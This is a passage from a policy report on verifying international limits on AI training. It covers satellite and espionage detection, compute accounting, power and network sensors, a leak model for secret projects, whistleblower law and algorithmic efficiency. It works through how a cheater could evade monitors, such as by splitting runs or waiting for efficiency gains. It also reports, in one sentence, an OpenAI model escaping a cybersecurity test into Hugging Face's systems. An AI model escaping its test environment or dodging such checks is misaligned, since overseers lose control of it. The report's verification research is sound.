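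The claim about satellites is reasonable for the largest new sites but much weaker for medium-sized ones, and it doesn't cover a secret run inside a known site. Arnold's point about speed also applies most strongly to existing sites. The first building at Abilene took sixteen months to reach full operation, which would give a rival time to react, but the completed site could finish a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about a week.

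Arnold's main example of a miss is less convincing. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost much less to develop than the leading American ones, and senior American officials said it surprised them. But DeepSeek was a commercial developer, and the officials' surprise doesn't prove that intelligence agencies tried hard to follow it and failed. The agencies would presumably try harder to follow a government project to build superintelligence. The example supports his narrower claim that counting chips is a poor way to predict what a developer will achieve.

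### Whether spying closes the gap

Espionage could reveal what a training run is for, which satellites can't, because a company's internal messages may state it. Hendrycks and colleagues write that at most AI companies, a single unknown flaw in the office chat software or in employees' phones would be enough for such espionage. Shah and Feldman worry that shared data centers also give foreign companies physical access to places where their rivals' servers run.

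The Soviet case is less encouraging, since Western agencies apparently had no source inside Biopreparat until Pasechnik defected. But Biopreparat did most of its work before anyone could steal an institute's files over the internet, so its success at staying hidden may make modern espionage seem harder than it is.

Arnold thinks China can monitor American AI projects more easily than the United States can monitor Chinese ones. Security at Western laboratories has been lax, while leading Chinese companies have close ties to a government with few limits on domestic surveillance. Many Chinese companies do release their models openly, which gives outsiders some information. But if China can still see much more than the United States can, the deterrence would be one-sided.

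Spying also gives developers a strong reason to tighten security, because an agent who can find out how advanced a model is may be able to steal it too. Arnold adds that a state afraid of sabotage might deliberately understate its progress.

Even accurate intelligence may not convince anyone else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that had not yet been peer reviewed, lists national intelligence as one of six main ways to verify an agreement. It rates the effectiveness of intelligence as unclear and warns that other countries would have trouble checking the findings. American agencies had this problem after the Sverdlovsk outbreak, when they could not persuade Meselson.

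Espionage probably narrows the gap, but nobody outside the intelligence agencies can say by how much. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to have inspections as well as espionage, and to use the threat of sabotage to demand them, so that rivals can distinguish a dangerous project from a data center that runs consumer services. They suggest that AI systems could eventually carry out these inspections and report only whether the site was following the rules. They call this speculative, and Arnold objects to relying on tools that don't exist yet.

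### Checking the work on site

An on-site check would normally begin with the operator declaring what its chips had been doing. Monitors would then test whether the declaration was true and whether the declared work accounted for all the computing the site could have done. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls the second test compute accounting. It resembles material accounting, but monitors would count hours of chip use instead of chips.

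Small errors in accounting for chip use could hide a large training run. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents has 72 million chip-hours in 30 days. If monitors could account for 95 percent of them, the remaining 3.6 million would be enough for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, using 8-bit numbers at 40 percent utilization. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take about four years at the same rate. The RAND paper therefore recommends external sensors mainly for agreements that can tolerate a small undeclared share of computing.

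Researchers have proposed several kinds of check, which differ in how soon monitors could use them and how much the host would have to allow:

| Method | What it could show | Readiness | What the host would have to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | How many chips are present and whether they stay there | Usable now | Foreign visitors and permanent cameras |
| Power sensors | Whether chips are training or serving | Tested on single chips and in simulation | Sensors on its power cables and, for some methods, temporary access to its chips |
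| Network recorders | Whether data traffic fits the declared work | Under research; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Recording devices on its network |
| Re-running declared work | Whether a program really produced the claimed result | Needs more research and computers both sides trust | Protected access to code, data and models |
| Records made by the chips | Which code and data produced a model | Not yet secure enough | Chips with special security features, possibly replacing existing ones |

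Inspectors are the most practical option for now. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that they could start immediately if states let them in, while most other methods need years of research. The host's representatives already accompany nuclear inspectors at all times, and could do the same in data centers. But inspectors can't tell what the chips compute by counting them and watching the doors.

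Power sensors could help identify training runs inside a known data center. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) tested a sensor on the power supply of a single AI chip, using seventeen openly available models and twenty-five kinds of non-AI work. The method distinguished training from other work with 97 percent accuracy, even for model families that were new to it.

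A monitor can instead record what permitted work looks like and flag anything different. Kimpson (2026) tested this in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, using one Nvidia H200 and a very small model. The system flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second periods that contained forbidden training, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. The monitor needs temporary access to the host's chips to make the recordings, and the recordings have to be complete. When Kimpson left out idle periods, the system flagged nearly all idle time.

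One alarm is not enough to estimate the rate reliably. But if each of 100,000 chips produced a false alarm every 8.8 hours, monitors would get about 270,000 false alarms a day. They would have to combine readings from many chips, or put one sensor on each rack of servers and accept less precise results.

A meter for the whole building would be much simpler to install. In simulations, Kimpson and colleagues detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, taken only twice a second. The false-alarm rate was 1 percent, which would mean about three false alarms a day if monitors tested every five-minute period separately. Other machines with a similar cycle can also set off the detector, and nobody has tried it on measurements from a real data center. Even if it works there, it will show only that training is taking place, which many agreements would allow.

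A monitor could use network records to check an operator's declaration of the work done in its data center. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all data that enters or leaves a data center as hashes, which are short codes calculated from the data. A monitor can't read the data from a hash, but even a small change in the data would produce a different hash. The operator would later have to show that its declared work matched the recorded hashes. The method doesn't determine whether the declared work is allowed, and it can't find undeclared data centers.

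Monitors could also restrict the connections between chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The outside connections could carry text to and from customers, but not the much larger amounts of data that chips exchange in a big training run. According to that report, this would probably need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the operator's code. The host could no longer switch those chips freely between serving customers and large-scale training.

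Monitors would get more detail by re-running declared work. They would choose random segments of a training run, repeat them on trusted computers and compare the results with the operator's. The RAND paper suggests that the monitor could supply and operate these computers while the host controlled what information left the room. This would give each side some protection, but the host would still have to put its most valuable code and models on its rival's computers.

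In principle, the chips themselves could keep the best records. Some already have security features that can certify which program they ran. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that current versions do not support work spread over several chips, while frontier training uses hundreds or thousands. According to the RAND paper, existing features also probably could not withstand a determined government. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. However, the British government's AI Security Institute has piloted this kind of technology with the AI company Anthropic, to test a model without exposing confidential information.

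### What is left after the work

A biological inspector may find very little after the owner has cleaned a plant, as Iraq did, because a properly sterilized fermenter doesn't show what grew in it last. Nor can an inspector check a vaccine factory's records by growing last year's batch again. A data center could offer much better evidence. If the operator has kept the code, the data and saved copies of the model, a monitor can repeat part of the computation and see whether it gives nearly the same result.

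Inspectors can still learn more from the equipment in a biological facility than in a data center. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes computing power as much more dual-use than even DNA synthesis tools. British and American visitors to Biopreparat's institutes could at least ask why an institute needed chambers for explosive tests. A rack of AI chips would not raise such a question, because visitors would expect to see one in a data center.

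Monitors would also need access before the run began, because sensors have to be in place and records kept while the chips are working. If monitors first arrived as late as the first visit to Biopreparat in 1991, they would find the chips but might have no independent record of what the chips had computed.

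## How many people must keep the secret

The people who set up a forbidden training run will remember it even if the data center keeps no record of it. Pasechnik and Alibek revealed facts about Biopreparat that satellites and inspectors could not establish. How long another project could stay secret depends partly on how many people know about it and how likely each is to talk.

### A simple model of leaks

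Suppose N people know a secret, and each has the same small chance r of revealing it in any given year. Over t years, the expected number of leaks is N × r × t. If people act independently, the chance of at least one leak is:

P(exposure by time t) = 1 − exp(−N × r × t)

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) used a model of this kind to test whether large conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, could stay hidden. Grimes assumed that everyone involved tries to keep the secret and that a single leak, deliberate or accidental, would expose it.

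Grimes estimated r from three secrets that insiders exposed. For each one, he assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50 percent by the time it came out, and solved for r. Edward Snowden revealed the National Security Agency's internet surveillance program, PRISM, after about six years. Dividing the risk among the agency's 30,000 staff gives a rate of 4.09 in a million per person per year. The Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service withheld penicillin from African-American men with syphilis, gives 4.20 in a million. A scandal over unsound forensic work at the FBI involved only about 500 people and gives 245 in a million, about sixty times the PRISM figure. Grimes used the lowest rate to favor the conspirators.

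In *Correction* (2016), Grimes fixed an error that affected cases where the number of people changes over time. The error did not affect his results for a constant number. His formula differs slightly from the one above because it never allows more than one expected leak a year. The two formulas give nearly the same result for 30,000 people. For the 411,000 who worked for NASA at its peak, his gives a 95 percent chance of exposure after 3.7 years, and the simpler one gives the same chance after 1.8 years.

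Biopreparat had at least 30,000 staff and had been running for about 15.5 years, from April 1974 to October 1989, when Pasechnik defected. At a rate of 4 leaks per million people per year, the expected number of leaks over that period is 1.86 and the chance of exposure is 84 percent. For an AI project with 1,000 people over two years, the expected number is 0.008 and the chance is about 1 percent. The table includes two other sizes of AI project and the results at the FBI rate.

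| Project | r = 4 in a million | r = 245 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Biopreparat: 30,000 people, 15.5 years | 84% | over 99% |
| AI project: 10,000 people, 2 years | 8% | 99% |
| AI project: 1,000 people, 2 years | 0.8% | 39% |
| AI project: 100 people, 2 years | 0.08% | 5% |

The choice of leak rate r matters a great deal for the AI project. The FBI rate is clearly too high for the Soviet Union, since Biopreparat would have leaked about seven times a year at that rate, but it may not be too high for a company in California.

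### Why the numbers are rough

Nobody can count the secrets that people have kept. *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen 2022) raises this objection to Grimes, drawing on the philosopher David Coady. If many large secrets have never come out, the true r is lower than any estimate based on the exposed ones. Grimes acknowledges the possible bias but thinks his other assumptions, which favor the conspirators, more than offset it.

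One of those assumptions is that the entire staff of the National Security Agency knew about PRISM. N should include only people who know enough to expose the secret. At Biopreparat, that may have been a small minority, because most staff did not know the overall plan. If it was 3,000 people, the estimated chance of exposure falls from 84 percent to 17. But most of the agency's staff probably knew nothing about PRISM either, which would mean that r is too low. If a tenth of the staff knew in both cases, r rises tenfold as N falls tenfold, and the estimate for Biopreparat returns to 84 percent. Compartmentalization therefore lowers the estimate only to the extent that it is stricter than the agency's. For an AI project whose 1,000 members all know what they are doing, the higher r raises the estimated chance of exposure from about 1 percent to 8.

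The model also leaves out how people influence each other. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, which uses the corrected version, calls the process "memoryless", meaning that past events don't change anyone's chance of talking. In reality, that chance depends partly on opportunity, which Pasechnik got on a trip to France. Colleagues may also encourage each other to speak, or frighten each other into silence. If leaks tend to come in clusters, long periods without any are more likely than the formula implies.

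Hagen also doubts that one leak is always enough, since people often don't believe an informant. The émigré report of an accident at Sverdlovsk appeared in 1979, and Western experts were still arguing about it nine years later. He adds that many secrets only have to last until the plan has succeeded. An AI developer that needs six months to finish a training run may not care much if someone exposes the run in the third year.

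A leak can also reach a foreign government without reaching the public, as Pasechnik's did at first. All three of Grimes's cases became public, so his estimate leaves out secrets that an informant passed only to a foreign intelligence service. The Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*. The American public learned in August 1945 that the project had built atomic bombs, but by then Soviet intelligence had informants inside it, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs. An informant like Fuchs would be useful to a state monitoring an AI agreement, even if the public learned nothing.

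### Closed borders and open laboratories

Soviet citizens could not leave the country without permission, and the KGB guarded Biopreparat's secrets. AI researchers at Western companies can resign, join a competitor, publish papers and talk to reporters. This should make r higher for an AI company than it was for Biopreparat, though nobody has measured it.

A government AI project could bring back some of the older restrictions on staff. At Los Alamos, where the Manhattan Project designed its bombs, scientists lived on site with their families, and the authorities monitored their communications. They could discuss their work only with their closest colleagues. AI Frontiers reports doubts that AI engineers would accept such terms. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, expects that top engineers would join a startup rather than live in rural North Dakota. By some counts, nearly half of the best AI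 researchers come from China, and the American government might not be able to complete background checks on many of them.

Sella Nevo, who led a RAND study on protecting AI models, thinks only the small groups with direct access to the most advanced model's parameters would need the strictest rules. Limiting the rules to these groups would make them easier for staff to accept and keep N low. A government that already restricts travel and the press would have less trouble getting staff to accept strict rules, so r could vary as much between countries as between AI and biology.

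### How many researchers there are

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier AI. The low end covers technical staff at the leading companies. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall figure, though counting every software engineer and AI chip company employee would give tens of millions.

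That is about as many people as Biopreparat employed, but these researchers work for competing companies, and no secret project would need them all. Scher also guesses that if governments made frontier research a crime, total effort would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative. For 30,000 researchers, that would leave the equivalent of 300 to 3,000 people, possibly divided among several projects, so a secret project of 1,000 people would be large.

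The field's small size also helps monitors, because they can work out whom a secret project would want to hire. Scher suggests that intelligence agencies start with the people and organizations most likely to do forbidden research and look for signs of recruitment. Koopmanschap and Barten list monitoring researchers' employment as one way to find a hidden data center. If several hundred known specialists left their jobs and stopped publishing, a rival might notice even if none of them told anyone about the project. The leak model omits this kind of detection because it counts only disclosures by insiders.

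Electricians and construction workers would know that an AI data center existed, and chip suppliers might know what was in it, but few of them would need to know which model was being trained there. The number of people who must keep the secret is therefore much larger for a site's existence than for its purpose or current use.

### What AI staff have disclosed

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes several people who spoke up at AI companies. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked losing nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after the press reported the dispute. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing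 their concerns.

In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove the firing was retaliation, and that this uncertainty alone will discourage other employees from speaking.

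These cases show that some AI staff will take large personal risks to criticize their employers. But the cases are weak evidence about how long a forbidden training run would stay secret, because none of these people revealed a hidden project. They objected to risks and working conditions at companies whose main activities were already public. Staff at a secret project would have something more serious to report, but they would probably face heavier penalties, and their employer would have chosen them for loyalty.

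### Legal protection in late 2026

American law protects AI informants only in some circumstances. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only by government employees. Sayidali and colleagues explain that protection for private employees generally depends on the kind of wrongdoing, and that most states, though not New York, protect only people who report violations of the law. Someone who reported a dangerous but legal AI project might therefore have no protection. They give the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who warned the government of that risk beforehand.

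Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would apply the "substantial and specific danger" standard to AI companies. It would protect anyone who reasonably believed such a danger existed and stop companies from using contracts to force these disputes into private arbitration, but it would not offer rewards. Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

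In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that at the end of November, lawmakers were still negotiating what to add to that bill. Democrats won majorities in both houses that month, so anything left unfinished will go to a different Congress in January.

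The states have moved faster, but their laws are narrow. California's SB 53 protects safety disclosures only if the danger could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Late amendments also reduced the number of people who qualify, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). In July 2026, Illinois passed a similar AI safety law that also requires yearly outside audits, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). An audit would bring in people whose careers don't depend on the company. A Utah bill would have let AI whistleblowers sue, but it failed in the state senate after the White House opposed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

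The European Union's AI Act extends existing whistleblower protections to people who report violations of the act, according to *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (2026). The paper looks for a reporting system that would let informants plausibly deny having made a report but still let auditors use the reports to decide whom to investigate. This could help in a small project, where an employer might otherwise guess who made a report from its content.

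All of these laws depend on the informant's own government wanting to know. They would do little for an engineer in a classified program that the government ran in violation of a treaty.

### Rewards, asylum and interviews

An international agreement could offer informants protection outside their own country. Scher reviews 28 ways to check compliance with restrictions on AI research and concludes that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably work best against secret projects. He proposes anonymous reporting channels, financial rewards, and guaranteed asylum for informants and their families. For the rewards, he cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty organization that collected no fines would need another source of money.

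In the leak model, rewards and asylum would raise r. A project of 1,000 people would have an even chance of exposure within two years if r were about 350 in a million, which is almost 90 times the PRISM rate but only 1.4 times the FBI rate. Good incentives could therefore make a large difference if AI staff are already fairly willing to talk, but they would have to be extremely effective if AI staff are as discreet as Grimes's lowest estimate.

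Monitors could also question researchers instead of waiting for them to come forward. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention already have the right to interview staff at the facilities they visit. Scher suggests that a researcher's own government might oversee the interview to prevent abuse, but an official in the room could intimidate the researcher. He would also fund research into lie detection, although scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening. He proposes that at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign statements that their organization is doing no forbidden research. He thinks this would be cheap but ineffective against a highly competent cheat.

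*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes whistleblower programs and interviews as two separate layers of verification that need no complicated new technology. It rates the effectiveness of both as unclear, because that depends on how many people are involved, how loyal they are and how well they lie. Compartmentalization adds another difficulty, since most of the Soviet scientists who worked on the defensive program, Problem 5, could have truthfully denied any knowledge of offensive work.

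### If AI systems do the research

A secret project would need fewer people if AI systems did more of the work. Scher writes that the leading companies are trying to automate the work of their engineers and researchers, and he expects large changes within several years. Most AI research now requires both human experts and computing power. He argues that computing power alone would be sufficient once AI systems are good enough at research.

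Cutting the staff of a two-year project from 1,000 people to 100 would lower its chance of exposure tenfold at the PRISM rate, to less than a tenth of a percent. At the FBI rate, the chance would fall from 39 percent to 5 percent. The actual reduction could be larger, because 100 loyal people are easier to find and watch than 1,000. But each of the 100 would probably know more about the project, so a single defector could do more damage.

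It is uncertain how far automation can reduce the staff. Scher acknowledges that humans are still important in AI research and notes that researchers disagree about how much the supply of computing power limits progress. If experiments are the main bottleneck, a project with plenty of automated researchers might still be limited by its chips. People would also have to obtain those chips, keep the data center running and decide what the project was for, and some of them would know enough to expose it.

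Automation would also change what monitors look for. AI systems are easy to copy and much harder to find than human researchers, especially if they are small enough to run on ordinary computers. But constantly watching an AI system raises fewer legal and moral objections than constantly watching a person. Monitors could require data centers to scan everything their AI systems read and write for signs of forbidden research, although users might disguise their requests. The scans would also miss any system running on undeclared chips. Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem in enforcing limits on AI research.

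## How better algorithms shrink the footprint

A smaller data center is easier to hide, and better algorithms let a developer train an equally capable model with fewer chips. Algorithmic efficiency, or how little computing a given level of AI capability requires, has improved for more than a decade as researchers have found better model designs, training methods and data.

Suppose the computing that a fixed capability requires falls by a factor g every year. A run that draws P megawatts today would draw P/g next year and P/g² the year after. If monitors cannot pick out sites below a detection floor of F megawatts, the run drops out of sight after:

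Years = ln(P/F) ÷ ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The 200-megawatt run worked out earlier would have to shrink twentyfold to reach a floor of 10 megawatts. That takes about 2.7 years if g is 3, 1.7 years if g is 6, and 1.1 years if g is 16.

The time monitors gain from better detection grows only with the logarithm of the improvement. Lowering their detection floor from 10 megawatts to 1 would gain them about two years at g = 3, but only ten months at g = 16.

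Better chips shorten these times. If each year's chips do h times as much computing per watt, the run's power falls by a factor of g × h each year. In the earlier comparison of Nvidia's chips, the same run needed 130 to 150 megawatts of installed capacity on H100s and 85 on B200s, which Nvidia announced two years later, so h is roughly 1.3. Including this gain shortens the 2.7 years to 2.2. A country that can't buy the newest chips would not get the full benefit.

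The 200-megawatt starting point also favors the monitors, because it assumes that the developer uses H100s and 16-bit numbers and must finish in 100 days. A developer who used B200s and 8-bit numbers and took a year would need only about 23 megawatts for the same run. After nine months of algorithmic progress at g = 3, that would fall to 10 megawatts.

### Where the estimates come from

Anson Ho and others published the best-known estimate of g in 2024. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), they studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computing required for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months. That is a factor of 2.7 a year, which other researchers usually round to 3. Given the uncertainty in the halving time, the yearly factor could be anywhere from about 1.8 to 6.3.

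The newer models in the 2024 study had better algorithms but also used more computing, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. One critic argues that correcting for this could cut the total estimated gain tenfold.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale. To separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more computing, they compared models within three families of Meta's Llama models. Models in a family share the same training recipe and differ mainly in size, so the comparison shows how much capability extra computing adds. The researchers attributed any improvement that computing could not explain to algorithms.

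Their model is C = k × ln(F) + b, where C is capability, F is the FLOP used in training, and b is the quality of the algorithms. Across the Llama families, k averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computing needed to reach a given capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

This result depends heavily on k, because k is in the exponent. The Llama 2 family alone gives a factor of 4 a year, and the Llama 3.1 family gives 20. With statistical error included, the range is 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to drop it. When they followed the models with the best algorithms at each date, instead of the most capable ones, they got about 9 a year.

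The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates the rate at 16 to 60 times per year, using models from 2023 to 2025. It measures how quickly developers can match a capability that someone else has already reached. It fits a trend line to the models that needed the least training compute for their capability, and it includes gains from post-training, which is further training after a model's main run.

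A secret project that wanted last year's capability would be catching up in this sense, so the figure is relevant, but it may be too high. Developers can tune newer models to do well on popular tests, which would make the gain look larger than it is. Some small models are also distilled, meaning they learned from a larger model's outputs, and their computing totals leave out the larger model's training. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models for this reason. A secret developer could still use distillation if it had access to a stronger model.

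The newest estimate is lower, at a factor of about 2.5 a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. Tadepalli, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), made it in October 2026 by combining four measurements. He gave half the weight to the falling cost of running models, because he wanted to know how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips could support. The other half comes from three studies of training, one of them about image recognition. Averaging only those three on his logarithmic scale gives a factor of about 1.9, at which the example run would take 4.5 years to reach the floor.

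Tadepalli cites much larger falls in the price of using AI, with the price of a fixed capability dropping by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. These falls partly reflect cheaper hardware, changes in companies' pricing, and small models that cost more to train so that they will be cheaper to run. A fall in price therefore doesn't mean that the training run shrank by the same amount.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

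All of these estimates treat efficiency as one number that applies to every training run. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by removing improvements from a modern language model to measure each one's effect. Most of the improvements individually cut the computing needed by less than half. Together they made a small model about 8 times as efficient as one with a pre-2017 design, compared with the 22 times predicted by multiplying the individual gains.

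The researchers could explain a gain of less than 100-fold for small models, even when they included improvements they had not tested. The 2024 study had estimated a total gain of 22,000-fold since 2012.

Two changes seem to explain most of the difference, and both matter more in larger runs. The first was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which most language models now use. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient at one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Extrapolating to the large runs of 2023 gives a factor of about 350. The second was a better rule for dividing a computing budget between a bigger model and more data, which improved efficiency by a factor of 3.7 at that scale.

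Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold for large runs, or a factor of about 2.1 per year. The two changes account for 88 percent of that gain on a logarithmic scale. For very small runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain over the same period may have been only about twentyfold, less than the improvement in hardware.

The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, and the researchers extrapolated the results to runs of about 10²² FLOP. A small error in the slope would change the totals considerably. The researchers also did not test improvements in data or innovations from after 2023.

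| Estimate | Yearly fall in computing required | Years from 200 MW to 10 MW | Same, with chips improving 1.3 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 times | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Tadepalli | 2.5 times | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| The 2024 study, rounded | 3 times | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| MIRI Technical Governance Team, low end | 16 times | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| MIRI Technical Governance Team, high end | 60 times | 0.7 | 0.7 |

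The scale effect creates a problem for the formula, because a rate measured against an old algorithm may be a poor guide to what a developer can save today. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of ever larger models that all use the same modern design. The models' efficiency appears to grow by 63 percent a year when compared with LSTMs, because the gap widens with size, but their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of 2. A cheater who already uses a modern design already has the savings from switching to transformers.

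Progress may also be much less smooth than a yearly rate suggests. The 2024 study estimated that the transformer cut the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. Another discovery of that size would cut the 200-megawatt run to 28 megawatts as soon as a developer could use it. Monitors might have no warning, especially if the discoverer kept the discovery secret.

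Some algorithmic gains shift the footprint from training to use. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved results by as much as a tenfold increase in training computing would have, according to an estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite. But they need much more computing to run. A secret developer could use a smaller training site, but it would need more chips whenever it used the model heavily.

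### Yesterday's capability and the frontier

The formula applies to a fixed capability, such as matching the best model of 2025. The largest developers have used better algorithms to build more capable models rather than to save electricity, and they have also bought more chips. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the computing used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. At that pace, the largest runs of 2030 would use roughly 3,000 times as much computing as those at the time of the report.

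Pilz, Heim and Brown argue that greater efficiency gives more people access to a given capability and also lets the developers with the most computing power build more capable systems than before. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the biggest efficiency gains appear at large scale, those developers benefit more.

The visible footprint of training a model to a given capability is therefore shrinking, while that of the largest data centers is growing. At g = 3, a run that needs 200 megawatts today would need 67 next year and 22 the year after. Over the same two years, the largest single data center would grow from about one gigawatt to more than five if the record kept doubling every ten months. A satellite analyst could get better at following the leading companies while losing sight of everyone two or three years behind them.

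If the worry is that one state will use the most advanced AI to dominate the others, its rivals need to monitor the most advanced projects. To lead, a project would need at least roughly as much computing power as its competitors, unless it had much better algorithms. For now, that much computing power requires a site so large that it is hard to hide.

Other dangers depend on what a model can do, regardless of what models others have. A model that could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon would be just as useful to the amateur even if better models existed elsewhere. Once the first developer reaches such a capability, others can reach it with less and less computing, and the formula gives roughly how long their training runs will remain visible. If the first run took a gigawatt, later ones would fall to the 10-megawatt floor after 4.2 years at g = 3, 2.6 years at g = 6, or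 1.7 years at g = 16.

Defenders could use that time. By then the leading developers would have stronger models, which might help governments find software flaws or detect an outbreak early. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, doubt this would be enough. Some uses of AI, possibly including biological weapons, may favor the attacker so much that no affordable defense works. Even where defense is eventually possible, attackers may have the tools before defenders are ready.

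Without an agreement to stop large training runs, a dangerous capability would probably appear first at a large, well-known site, and the world would have some warning before small sites could reproduce it. If governments banned such runs, nobody would reach the capability in the open, and the first project to reach it might be a small secret one that had waited for algorithms to improve.

A developer can also avoid training a model from scratch by stealing one or downloading one that a company has released. Adapting it takes much less computing than the original run required. Scher and colleagues argue that once a dangerous model exists, an agreement would have to control the use of chips to run it as well as to train new models.

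### Research on a few chips

Much of the research that produces better algorithms leaves almost no physical trace. In 2025, Peter Barnett, also of MIRI, studied how much computing power researchers had used to develop the innovations behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. According to Scher, Barnett found that about half of the innovations had taken fewer than 8 H100-equivalents and around 10²¹ FLOP or less.

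Eight H100s fit in a single server and draw about 10 kilowatts. They could do 10²¹ FLOP in about two days using 8-bit numbers at 40 percent utilization. Scher considers such a cluster effectively undetectable and knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of this size worldwide.

Because research can be done with so few chips, he infers that it looks harder to detect than the weapons programs intelligence agencies searched for in the past. The comparison is strongest for nuclear programs. Early biological research could be just as inconspicuous, as Iraq's ten-person group was in 1985.

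Barnett counted innovations without weighting them by how much each improved efficiency. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a couple of large innovations produced most of the gain. A laboratory that found half of the innovations could therefore have made much less than half of the progress, or much more if it found one of the large ones.

Small experiments can also mislead. Engineers at AI companies report that many ideas work well in a small test and then fail in a large run. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method could also make a small model worse and a large one better, in which case researchers with few chips would probably discard it. A secret project that wanted to improve on the best existing methods would eventually have to test its ideas at larger scale, which would make it easier to find.

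How much larger is uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues identified the transformer's growing advantage with very small models, by measuring how quickly each design improved as they made it bigger. A secret group could use the same technique, but Gundlach and colleagues already knew that the transformer had succeeded. The secret group would have to pick out the next successful design from many candidates, most of which would fail.

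The need for larger tests also gives monitors a way to detect secret research through the data centers they already watch. A group with a small hidden cluster might develop a new method there and then try to use it in a large declared run. Scher proposes that inspectors review the code for such runs to check that it contains only known or harmless methods. An unfamiliar method would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research. Inspectors could automate the review to protect the owner's secrets. The review would not help if the group also had a large hidden site, and inspectors might not recognize a new method that the group had disguised.

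### Training across many sites

A developer might also try to hide a large run by dividing it among many small data centers. In ordinary training, chips constantly exchange results, which requires very fast connections, so they usually sit close together. Low-communication methods let each group of chips work alone for longer and share less data.

Koopmanschap and Barten count these methods among the trends that make any compute threshold harder to enforce, because they could let the same computing run on scattered hardware, including consumer graphics cards. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* likewise says monitors would have to rule out large, decentralized collections of chips as well as hidden data centers.

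Dividing a run makes each site less conspicuous but gives monitors more sites to find. Suppose a developer splits the 200-megawatt run among 20 sites of 10 megawatts, and monitors have a 10 percent chance of discovering each one. If the discoveries are independent, the chance that monitors find at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 percent. Splitting a run can also increase the computing it needs, because a model trained on groups of chips that rarely share results tends to learn less from the same amount of work. If the run needed a quarter more computing, the developer would need 25 sites, and the chance of discovery would rise to 93 percent.

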